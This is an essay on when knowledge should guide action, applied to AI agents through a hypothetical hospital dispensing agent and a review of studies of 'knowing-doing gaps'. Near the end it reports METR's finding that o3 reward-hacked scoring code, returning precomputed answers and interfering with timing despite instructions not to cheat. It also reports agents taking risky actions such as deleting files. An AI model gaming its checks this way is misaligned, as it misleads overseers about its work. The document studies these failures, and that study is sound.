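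Bengio and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they treat releasing an answer as a possible action that the scaffold must assess. The scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. On this view the system does act when it answers, but its engineers have written down the aim behind the action, and others can inspect it.

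Forecasts that make themselves true are the most difficult case. Suppose a hospital asks how likely a drug is to run out this month. If it publishes 10%, doctors order as usual and the probability is 10%. If it publishes 80%, they hoard the drug and the probability is 80%. Both forecasts are accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't settle which to publish, yet the choice largely determines whether patients get the drug. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor estimates only what would happen if the hospital published each figure, and the scaffold chooses by criteria fixed in advance. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a separate study of such forecasts, agrees that in this design the choice arises in the scaffold, not the Predictor.

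The objection is right that the complete system has effects and chooses between them, but it doesn't follow that the Predictor's knowledge moves it to act. A nurse may run for a doctor because a thermometer reads 40 degrees, but the thermometer didn't give that reading in order to make her run. Engineers could test the Predictor by keeping the question and the evidence the same while changing what people will do with the answer. A disinterested Predictor would give the same estimate of the patient's risk every time. If the estimate instead shifted towards whatever produced a certain outcome, the Predictor would be pursuing an aim.

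### Would a system that knew moral truths act on them?

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave well because it would discover what is right. This assumes that there are moral truths, that high intelligence is enough to discover them, and that knowing them produces a motivation strong enough to override any other goal. J. L. Mackie found the last assumption in Plato, who thought that people could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their knowledge of the good would ensure that they pursued it. Mackie denied that anything in the world has this power to motivate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers who disagree with him about moral truth still reject the idea that grasping it produces an overriding motive. Even a successful defence of internalism would therefore not be enough to make the argument work.

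In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) rejects the argument's conclusion. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. One of his examples is a highly intelligent system whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The Humean theory supports the thesis, because if beliefs never motivate by themselves, no discovery can by itself give a system a goal.

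Bostrom also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A system's moral beliefs might motivate it less strongly than its other desires do. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such motivating beliefs. Or its design might be so unlike a human mind's that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom's thesis relies on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", which he uses for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers the man irrational, but Bostrom points out that he could still be excellent at planning. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes moral understanding can deny that the sand-counting system is really intelligent, but the system would be no less dangerous, because it could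 still predict and plan.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that intelligent systems will usually have strange goals, or that training can't give them good ones. Training might reliably connect a system's moral judgements to its actions, much as Brink thinks sympathy does in people. Engineers would then have to check that the connection held, because the judgements alone wouldn't guarantee it.

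Scientist AI would be a hard case for internalists. The Predictor would learn that many people have said torture is wrong. Internalists would not expect this to motivate anything, because it is a fact about what people say and so resembles Hare's "wrong" in inverted commas. But engineers could also query the Predictor for the probability that torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would converge on the moral truth, and their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false. But if it gave a probability of 99% on good grounds, and torture is wrong, engineers would seem to have built something like Patrick. An internalist could deny that the Predictor had made a moral judgement, but she would need a reason other than its lack of motivation.

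## When does knowing something make it right to act on it?

Even if knowledge doesn't move anyone to act, it may make an action reasonable. The tired pharmacist who left a safe drug in the tray had good reason to release it, apparently because she knew it was safe. In standard decision theory, however, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value given her credences, whether or not any of them amounts to knowledge.

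Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, object that people ordinarily judge actions by what the person knew. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if he was very confident and the needle turns out to be safe. They propose a knowledge norm of action: where a choice depends on a proposition p, one may treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p. A choice depends on p when the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. The dispensing agent's choice depends on whether the drug is safe, since it should release a safe drug and refer an unsafe one.

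Hawthorne and Stanley's best-known example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She reasons that the ticket will lose and keeping it will bring her nothing, so she should sell. The reasoning is absurd, although her premise is 99.99% likely to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that she doesn't know the ticket will lose.

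Decision theory can also explain why the ticket's owner shouldn't sell, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average (5,000/10,000 dollars). Hawthorne and Stanley therefore need a case where selling is right. Suppose the buyer offers five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars. The owner should accept because the offer is more than the ticket is worth, but it still seems wrong for her to accept on the ground that the ticket will lose. The knowledge norm applies to a person's reason for acting, which can be bad even when the action is right.

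It is less clear that the norm applies to machines. People can predict the behavior of many ordinary artifacts by treating them as having partial beliefs and desires, but Hawthorne and Stanley would not infer from this that the artifacts have reasons for acting. If the dispensing agent has no such reasons, the norm still applies to the hospital's staff, who decide what actions the agent's verdicts may trigger.

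### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory gives a simple rule for the agent. Let referring an order count as zero, releasing a safe drug as a gain of 1, and releasing an unsafe drug as a loss of L. If the drug is safe with probability p, the expected value of releasing it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

Suppose the drug is a skin cream, and releasing it when it is unsafe loses 10. The agent should release it if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the drug is a heart medicine and the loss is 100, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. If p is 95% for both drugs, the expected value of releasing the cream is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and that of releasing the heart medicine is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05. So the agent should release the cream and refer the heart medicine, even though its reliability and aims are the same in both cases.

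The rule can lead to the wrong action if the probability it starts from is wrong. If the patient is on dialysis and the agent is right about such patients only 60% of the time, the true expected value of releasing even the cream is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4.

### Can higher stakes take knowledge away?

On a traditional view, whether a true belief is knowledge depends only on things connected with its truth, such as the evidence for it and the reliability of the process behind it. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, argue that it also depends on what the believer has at stake. In one of their examples, someone drives home the night before Thanksgiving without stopping to buy yams, and defends this by saying that he knows there are some at home. They reconstruct the defence in four steps:

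1. He knows that there are yams at home.
2. He knows that if there are yams at home, driving straight home is the best thing he can do.
3. So he knows that driving straight home is the best thing he can do.
4. So it is rational for him to drive straight home.

The third step extends knowledge by deduction. The fourth assumes that it is rational to do what one knows to be best, which sounds absurd to deny. Fantl and McGrath conclude that someone knows p only if it is rational for her to act as if p is true, which means doing whatever would be rational on that assumption.

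They then add fallibilism, the view that people can know things without perfect evidence. Suppose a man remembers parking his car legally on a quiet street, and then learns that the police are about to ticket illegally parked cars there for the first time ever. His evidence about where he parked hasn't changed, but it may no longer be rational for him to stay indoors instead of checking. If so, he no longer knows that the car is legally parked.

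*Knowledge and Practical Interests* (Stanley 2005) also argues that knowledge depends on the stakes, but it holds that the actual stakes matter even when the person is unaware of them. Fantl and McGrath are not committed to this. Suppose a patient is about to travel somewhere so remote that nobody there could treat a bad reaction, and her record doesn't mention the trip. On Stanley's view, the trip could prevent the dispensing agent from knowing that the drug is safe, even though the agent has no way of finding out about it.

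The stakes don't even have to be high. *Interests*, which defends the view that knowledge depends on the knower's interests, describes Anisa, who has read in a good history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She then plays a game for money and bets on the date, taking a risk she could have avoided at no cost. *Interests* explains the case by claiming that Anisa knew the date while reading at home but lost this knowledge when she entered the game.

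These views describe the agent's two orders differently.

| View | Skin cream | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 95% is above the threshold, so release | 95% is below the threshold, so refer |
| Fantl and McGrath | The agent may know it is safe, so release | The agent doesn't know it is safe, so refer |
| Hawthorne and Stanley | The agent knows only that it is 95% likely to be safe, so release | The agent knows only that it is 95% likely to be safe, so refer |

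Hawthorne and Stanley's description follows from their assumption that whatever a person knows has probability 1 for her. If each drug is 95% likely to be safe given everything the agent knows, the agent doesn't know that either is safe. It may still know that each is 95% likely to be safe, and treat this as its reason.

All three views recommend the same actions, so the choice between them matters more for what the agent may pass on. Suppose it releases the cream and writes in the patient's record that her kidneys are known to be normal. Another system reads this before releasing the heart drug. On Fantl and McGrath's view, the first system may have known this while the second, with the same evidence, does not. Sosa's theory avoids this difficulty because, as Navarro explains, Sosa first asks whether a belief is reliable enough to store in memory and tell others, given a community's general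 needs, and only then whether it is reliable enough for a particular action. A simpler remedy is for the hospital to record the 95% figure and the evidence behind it.

Navarro agrees with Sosa that stakes should not affect this general kind of knowledge, but argues that a person's task should. In his example, Alice has a pile of letters from the 1950s. Many of the writers lied because they feared the government was reading their post, but one, Gordon, always told the truth. Alice reads in one of Gordon's letters that he has never met a Mr Clark. If she is researching daily life in the 1950s, her method is unreliable, because she could just as easily have picked up a liar's letter and believed it. If she is writing Gordon's biography, her method is reliable, because she will read only his letters. This is another form of the generality problem, and it applies to the dispensing agent too. A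 version that handles only dialysis patients and one that handles the whole hospital could reach the same verdict about the same patient, yet differ in reliability because they would handle different cases.

### Knowing something and still checking

In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) tests the two halves of the knowledge norm separately. To challenge the claim that knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it, she describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and decided to remove his diseased left kidney. That afternoon, the patient lies anaesthetised on the table while the surgeon reads his notes. A student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong one would be terrible.

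The nurse's answer sounds natural, and decision theory explains why. If removing the wrong kidney is 100,000 times as bad as having to check the notes, a check that would catch the error is worth making whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 100,000. A surgeon can surely know which kidney is diseased even if her chance of error is larger than that. A defender of the norm could reply that surgeons should follow a checking procedure whatever they know, since a rule with exceptions for confident surgeons would protect fewer patients. But a defender who says this concedes that the surgeon shouldn't simply act on what she knows.

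Bets raise the same problem without any professional rules. In Brown's example, Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would be irrational for her to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't. Hawthorne and Stanley could answer that the high stakes take away her knowledge, but they admit that this doesn't cover every case. Liz should also refuse a bet in which she wins a million-millionth of a penny if she is right and loses £3 if she is wrong, even though £3 is not a high stake.

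Hawthorne and Stanley also reply that accepting such a bet would be proper but would reveal a bad habit. Someone who bets heavily on what she knows will also bet heavily when she only seems to know, and sooner or later this will ruin her. Brown answers that if Liz could easily be wrong about such things, she doesn't know where she was born. If she could not easily be wrong, the habit will rarely lose her £3, and it is hard to see why such a habit should be a vice. People also habitually cross roads that look clear, though this very occasionally kills them.

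Hawthorne and Stanley also point out that people can know something without being able to know that they know it, which makes judgements about what they should do uncertain. Brown replies that this happens in borderline cases of knowledge, and that knowing one's own birthplace isn't one. She concludes that no single standard covers all reasoning about action. Sometimes knowledge is enough, sometimes less will do, and sometimes more is required. For example, a lecturer who remembers from an exam meeting that a student passed should still check the list before telling her.

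Lackey (2010), in *Acting on Knowledge*, also argues that knowing p doesn't always make it proper to act on p. In related work on assertion, she considers experts whose knowledge is entirely second-hand. Suppose a senior pharmacist has never seen a patient's record, but a trustworthy colleague tells her, without giving reasons, that a drug is safe for that patient. The pharmacist may know the drug is safe, but it seems wrong for her to assure the patient's doctor of this as though she had assessed it herself.

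One reply is that she doesn't really know. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, instead reject the demand that experts have their own grounds, because the division of labour in science makes isolated, second-hand assertions inevitable and frequent. A pharmacist who relied only on what she had assessed herself could not use a laboratory result. The fault in the example seems to be that she leads the doctor to expect that she can answer questions about the patient, when she can't. A dispensing agent that receives only the verdict "safe" from another system could avoid this fault by stating where the verdict came from.

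### Acting well without knowing

The other half of the norm forbids treating p as a reason without knowing it. In Brown's counterexample, a woman checks the train timetable online and leaves her office in time for the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but luckily the old one also lists an express at 12.20. As in Gettier's cases, her belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, yet she seems to have reasoned properly. The same is true of the dispensing agent when the database has swapped two patients' blood tests and both happen to be normal. If the result gave the agent no reason for suspicion, the agent was right to rely on it.

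Hawthorne and Stanley treat cases of this kind as excusable breaches of the norm, so the woman acted improperly but isn't to blame. Brown answers with a case where someone is at fault for *not* relying on a belief. A man finds a shopping list that, unknown to him, his children wrote as a game. Potatoes are on it, so he believes, correctly, that there are none at home, but he comes back from the shop with only beer. He can't defend himself by saying he didn't know they were out of potatoes. He should have relied on his belief, and having an excuse for relying on it wouldn't explain why he should have. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* also rejects the claim that only knowledge could warrant acting on p.

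Hawthorne and Stanley describe a case where justified belief doesn't seem to be enough to make it right to act. A woman remarries five years after her husband went missing in a war, reasonably believing that he is dead. When he returns from captivity, he can fairly complain that she didn't know he was dead. But her belief was false, so the case doesn't show that a justified true belief would have been insufficient. Brown's counterexample is stronger because it involves a belief that is justified and true but isn't knowledge.

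Schwarz objects more broadly that people often have to act without knowing what will work, and can only choose something that is likely enough to succeed and has acceptable drawbacks. Hawthorne and Stanley can answer that such people act on known probabilities, as the dispensing agent might when it releases the cream. Rich (2021) discusses a difficulty for this answer when a credence is very close to the threshold. Suppose the agent's credence that the cream is safe is 0.91, just above 10/11, but could easily have been 0.90. The agent then doesn't seem to know that the cream is likely enough to be safe, yet releasing it has the higher expected value. Rich points out that this difficulty depends on assuming that expected utility theory is the complete mathematical account of rational choice. It also matters little in practice, because the agent's expected gain from releasing the cream at 0.91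 is only 0.01.

### Knowing enough to use force

The question of how much a machine must know before it acts is gravest when the machine is a weapon. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt asks what the machine, the people who control it and the team they form would have to know, drawing on Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. She doesn't argue for or against such weapons.

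Devitt compares three imagined designs. The first acts only when it knows, which makes it very reliable in a narrow range of conditions. Her example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode checks the speed and course of incoming objects before it fires. The second acts on rational credences that may fall short of knowledge, as when a supply vehicle predicts how nearby objects will move and plans a route around them. The third, a drone, combines the two by using credences for low-risk actions such as navigating but requiring reflective knowledge before it targets anyone with lethal force.

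Devitt argues that even when a machine has reflective knowledge, lethal targeting also requires human input and control that comply with international humanitarian law. The people in control must know that the weapon is reliable and suited to the place where they use it, and this knowledge should be "safe, not lucky" and open to scrutiny. The machine must communicate its uncertainty to them, and information should flow in both directions. Reviewers also have to assess how the human-machine team as a whole knows what it is doing. Much of this knowledge is know-how, so they need tests of the team's behaviour in many simulated situations.

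Devitt also describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own vision, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its vision left, it may have to withdraw, even if its confidence is still high. She expects people to demand much more competence from such a machine than from a soldier, because a mistake in its programming could recur in thousands of copies. A hospital that shares its dispensing agent with other hospitals has the same reason to hold the agent to a high standard.

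Devitt's examples support the proposal less well for lethal decisions than for navigation. To demonstrate the combined design, she cites the Tomahawk missile, which corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps. But people choose the missile's target, so it doesn't have to identify civilians. Devitt says only that future systems might achieve reflective knowledge, and she leaves open how competent they would have to be before anyone should use them.

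### Two grades of knowledge, or a higher threshold?

A hospital could try a similar division, in which animal knowledge would be enough for low-stakes releases and reflective knowledge would be required for high-stakes ones. But Devitt's drone doesn't need even animal knowledge to navigate, and the dispensing agent shouldn't need it to release a skin cream. If the cream is 95% likely to be safe, releasing it is reasonable even if it turns out to be unsafe, in which case the agent didn't know it was safe.

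Animal knowledge isn't enough for low-stakes actions either. On Sosa's account, an agent can have animal knowledge when it happens to read a sound result while a fault is corrupting half of the laboratory's output. But if the agent's verdicts are right 95% of the time with sound results and 55% of the time with corrupted ones, only 75% of the creams it released during the fault would be safe, below the 91% threshold.

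There is more support for requiring something beyond first-order knowledge for grave actions. *Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* (2017) addresses the problem that an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it knows will risk everything on it. It proposes requiring higher orders of knowledge, such as knowing that one knows, when more valuable goods are at stake. Williamson has suggested that people in high-stakes cases often know the relevant fact but don't know that they know it, though *Against the Iterated Knowledge Account of High-Stakes Cases* (2017) raises three objections to his account. Brown also observes that a bet can be so lopsided that it would be irrational even for a person who knows that she knows to accept it. So no fixed level of knowledge is enough for every action, and the size of the possible loss still matters.

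Reflective knowledge, which requires a competent assessment of one's own competence, can still separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones when raising the threshold can't. Suppose the agent states 99.5% confidence for every heart drug it calls safe. It is right 99.5% of the time when the laboratory reports in the usual units, but only 60% of the time when the units are unfamiliar, which happens in 2% of these orders. Every verdict passes the 99% threshold, yet only 98.7% are right (0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.6), and the hospital loses about 0.30 per order on average. Raising the threshold to 99.4% would change nothing, and raising it above 99.5% would send every order to the pharmacist. An agent that noticed the unfamiliar units could refer those orders and release the rest, with an average gain of about 0.50 per release.

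A decision theorist can rightly reply that the agent's confidence was wrong. If it had taken the units into account, it would have stated 60% for those orders, and the ordinary threshold would have caught them. If an agent's credences already reflected everything it could tell about its own reliability, requiring it to reflect separately would add nothing to the decision. But a real system's stated confidence may not reflect signs of trouble that another check could detect, so the hospital has reason to require both the check and the threshold. The check can't replace the threshold, because an agent that competently recognises that it is 95% reliable about a heart drug should still refer the order.

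## Do AI agents act on what they appear to know?

The dispensing agent might answer every question about kidney disease correctly and still release the wrong drugs to patients with failing kidneys. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, in which a model gives the right answer or rationale and then acts against it. Measuring it requires a test of what the model knows, a record of what it does, and a standard for what it should have done. The tests of knowledge range from a full calculation to a yes-or-no answer after the model has acted, so two studies that both report a gap may have found different things.

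### Working out the best choice and making another

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each of which pays out at random around its own average. Pressing the button that has paid best so far earns something now, but trying others may reveal a better one. A well-known algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", handles this by giving each button a score. In its standard form the score is

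average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. She then presses the button with the highest score. The added term is large for buttons she has rarely pressed and infinite for one she has never pressed, so the algorithm tries everything at least once.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps. They counted its rationale as correct if its scores picked out the same button as the real algorithm, which happened 87% of the time. Yet they report that, even with a correct rationale, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made a greedy choice 58% of the time, meaning that it pressed the highest-scoring button among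 those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

By these definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the best one only when the model has never pressed the best button. That button keeps its top score until the model presses it, so a tendency to avoid untried buttons can count as a failure at step after step. The model's failures may therefore come from this one tendency rather than a general inability to act on its calculations. In support of this, Schmied and colleagues also found that Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as the algorithm when they made it start by trying every button.

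Schmied and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. The models reasoned in words before each choice, and training reinforced choices that earned high rewards. The trained models lost less and explored more. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons they tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter version and report training results for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. All three are small and old by current standards. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

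### Recognising a danger and going ahead

A language model will readily confirm that it is dangerous to run a command that deletes every file on a computer. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents apply such knowledge when they have tools. They collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they mattered, and built three tests from each run.

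| Test | What the model receives | How it passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | It says the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full record of the run | It says the run is risky | 60–88% |
| Execution | The same record, cut off before the risky action | It continues with full marks for safety | 5–26% |

The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all of which their developers have since replaced. Part of the drop in performance occurs before the models act. A model that passes the knowledge test but fails the identification test resembles Aristotle's man with the dry food, who knew the rule but didn't recognise the case. The drop is larger between identification and action, where models that can spot the danger in a record go on to cause it themselves.

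The tests probably exaggerate that drop. All 328 cases are risky, so a model that called everything risky would pass both question tests on every case. The questions also mention risk, whereas the instructions in the basic execution test are only to complete the task. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidance to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's pass rate on the execution test rose from 15.6% to 69.2%, although Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 4.9% to 16.5%. The researchers also selected runs in which agents had already acted badly, so the pass rates don't measure how often agents take such risks in ordinary use.

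The best results came from calling the same model a second time to criticise each proposed action, given a general description of the situation. With this check, DeepSeek-R1 passed 78.1% of the execution tests and Llama-3.1-70B passed 45.4%. So a model's judgement of risk can guide the whole system's actions if other software consults that judgement before acting. A hospital could similarly use a separate call to assess each release before the dispensing agent carries it out.

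### Seeing the problem and ordering the wrong amount

A bad outcome doesn't show whether an agent misread its situation or responded badly to a correct reading. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, designed a game to distinguish these failures. An agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, change. It has to infer these changes from a weekly report. Each week it must place an order, which may be for zero units, and write down its reasons. A second language model reads the reasons and lists the hidden problems they mention. If the agent mentions a problem that exists, Deb and Krishnan count it as having diagnosed that problem.

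They judge the orders by comparing the agent's total cost with the costs of two other policies. One is a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. The other is a reference policy that estimates the hidden conditions from the same reports the agent sees, and simulates about 200 possible futures before ordering. The agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

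In one game, the simple rule cost $9,101, Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539 and the reference policy cost $6,932. Sonnet therefore saved $562 compared with the simple rule, while the reference policy saved $2,169, which gives Sonnet a skill score of 562/2,169, or about 0.26. A negative score means that the agent did worse than the simple rule. Each model played 50 different games, once each.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
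|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed the problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, so noticing does not explain the large differences in skill. In one game, Sonnet correctly reported that the port was congested. It then counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as stock on its way, and ordered nothing even though it had been out of stock for two weeks. DeepSeek, by contrast, overreacted when a canal closed for two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units with 117 already in transit, though customers were buying only about 20 a week.

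The rate of shortages is a poor measure of the gap because an agent can do too much as well as too little. Shortages were also more common in weeks when a model had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one (34% against 19% for Sonnet). Deb and Krishnan explain that severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages.

The agents may not have known everything they needed. Identifying port congestion is easier than estimating how long it will last, and the right order depends on both. The reference policy used the game's true probabilities for how problems start and end, while the models had only a description in words. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore be due to ignorance of these probabilities.

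### Acting on what other people believe

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023), GPT-4 scored 93% on questions about characters' beliefs but only 50% when it had to choose an action that depended on those beliefs. People scored 100% and 90% on the same two tasks, and the scores expected from guessing were 50% and 26%. GPT-4 therefore used some of what it had inferred when choosing actions, but much less than people did.

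*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* introduces the ToMA benchmark, which extends the question to strategic choices in cooperative and competitive situations. The results show that correct reasoning about other people's mental states does not guarantee a choice that fits the reasoning. The paper proposes making a model analyse the others' perspectives before it decides, so that the decision has to depend on the analysis.

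Not every study here tests action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares how well models infer someone's mental state with how well they predict what she will do or judge what she did. Predicting someone else's behaviour is answering another question about the world, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to draw a conclusion rather than to act on one. *DialToM* (2026) nevertheless cites the *SimpleToM* result as evidence that leading models track mental states but fail to act on them.

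*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tests coordinated action in 16 models that process both images and text, with 200 trials for each model. Instructing a model to reason about others' beliefs at a particular depth did not reliably change its behaviour in the expected way. Most of the models failed to produce coherent nonverbal signals, and when signals were present, the agents receiving them failed to interpret and act on them. The receivers may not have understood the signals, so not all of the poor coordination can be counted as a failure to act on knowledge.

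### Declining to answer

An agent can also act against its own stated confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing. A model that is 80% confident should decline if a wrong answer loses ten points but answer if it loses one, by the same expected-value rule that applied to the skin cream.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty in this way and compared models' decisions with the best decisions given their stated confidence. The confidence stayed stable as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because the questions had not become harder. But the models still seldom declined to answer. On two difficult benchmarks their average score became negative, so they would have done better to decline every question. The scores improved when the researchers applied the optimal rule to the stated confidence afterwards, so the models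 had stated useful information that their decisions did not reflect.

In other experiments, models responded only partly to penalties for wrong answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but still did not maximise their expected score. They made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. The paper also describes a study in which models responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. When a single model was trained to handle many penalties, it adjusted only weakly, while models trained for one penalty each could outperform a rule applied from outside the model when the penalty was high.

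These results do not contradict the evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where changing a model's internal confidence changed how often it abstained. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that this causal result comes from one model, but there would be no conflict even if it held more widely. The causal experiment let models choose when to abstain and estimated the cut-off they used. A model can decline the questions it is least sure about without changing its cut-off when errors become more serious. If the dispensing agent worked like this, it would refer its most doubtful orders to the pharmacist but apply the same standard to heart drugs as to skin creams.

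The information an agent sees can also change whether it answers while barely changing its stated confidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether the price of an asset would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give a client a probability, search the web, or say that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they had no data and 54.0% of the time when they saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Between those two conditions, the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

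In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced the numbers on the panel with figures from other dates. On average, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full genuine one, and 36.8% with a full one on which everything except the asset's name was false. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four other models never answered and three nearly always did, regardless of the panel.

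The headline increase of 48 points counts any probability as a commitment, even 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the models that gave a probability were therefore telling the client something close to "it could go either way", which is largely consistent with believing that the outcome is unpredictable. Their answers were still misleading, since the price rose only 35% of the time when they put the probability of a rise between 55% and 65%.

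Aggarwal's most informative result comes from asking the models to decide whether the question was answerable before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called it unanswerable 90% of the time, and when they did, they almost never gave a probability. Asking this first cut the overall rate of answering from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. The models also answered nearly every question that the panel did settle, almost always correctly, so they could read the panel and were not simply reluctant to answer. The order of the questions changed what the models did, which suggests that a judgement a model can make may have no effect until something prompts the model to make it.

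### Knowing what the user wants

Some models act against users' wishes they can state correctly. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and METR's scoring code would time the program and compare its output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring code had already worked out, returned it instead of doing the calculation, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

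This behaviour was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function. On one of those tasks, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks o3 could probably tell the story was contrived.

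METR asked about the user's intention only after o3 had acted, so the model's answers are weak evidence that it had that intention in mind at the time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that the user wanted it to exploit the scoring. A small sample of its private reasoning showed it explicitly planning such exploits, but it could have done so while thinking that the task permitted them.

If o3 did know what the user wanted, its failure was unlike Gemma's. It made very good use of what it knew about the scoring code, but its knowledge of the user's wishes seems to have had little influence on what it did. We should expect this if agents use knowledge to pursue their aims and training had given o3 the aim of scoring well, a problem that better knowledge of the user's wishes would not fix. METR also suspects that training was the cause, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior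 earns a high reward, including cheating.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

The percentages in these studies come from different tests, so they don't show a trend from older models to newer ones, and comparisons within a study are more useful. Among Tang and colleagues' models, the drop from recognising a risk to avoiding it was almost unrelated to general capability (a correlation of −0.06). Aggarwal asked models unanswerable questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and the weather. With the fullest panel, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed to an answer, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 committed to one 86.1% of the time.

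The most detailed comparison is more encouraging. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. In each of 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings, they asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, and separately asked for the next action. GPT-6.1 both got every fact right and chose the wrong action in 9.9% of situations, compared with 15.3% for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the fast systems, and 23.9% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

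Li and colleagues emphasise that 85% of GPT-6.1's wrong actions followed correct answers about the facts, a larger share than for any other system. This seems to conflict with a shrinking gap, but the share can rise as the gap shrinks, because a model that rarely misreads anything has few other errors left to make. Many of the 9.9% also weren't real errors. In three simulated worlds, Li and colleagues calculated how many steps each choice would add and found that between 34% and 96% of GPT-6.1's supposed errors after correct reading were as good as the listed answer. In customer service, the benchmark often marked the model wrong for going back to the customer when it should have gone ahead.

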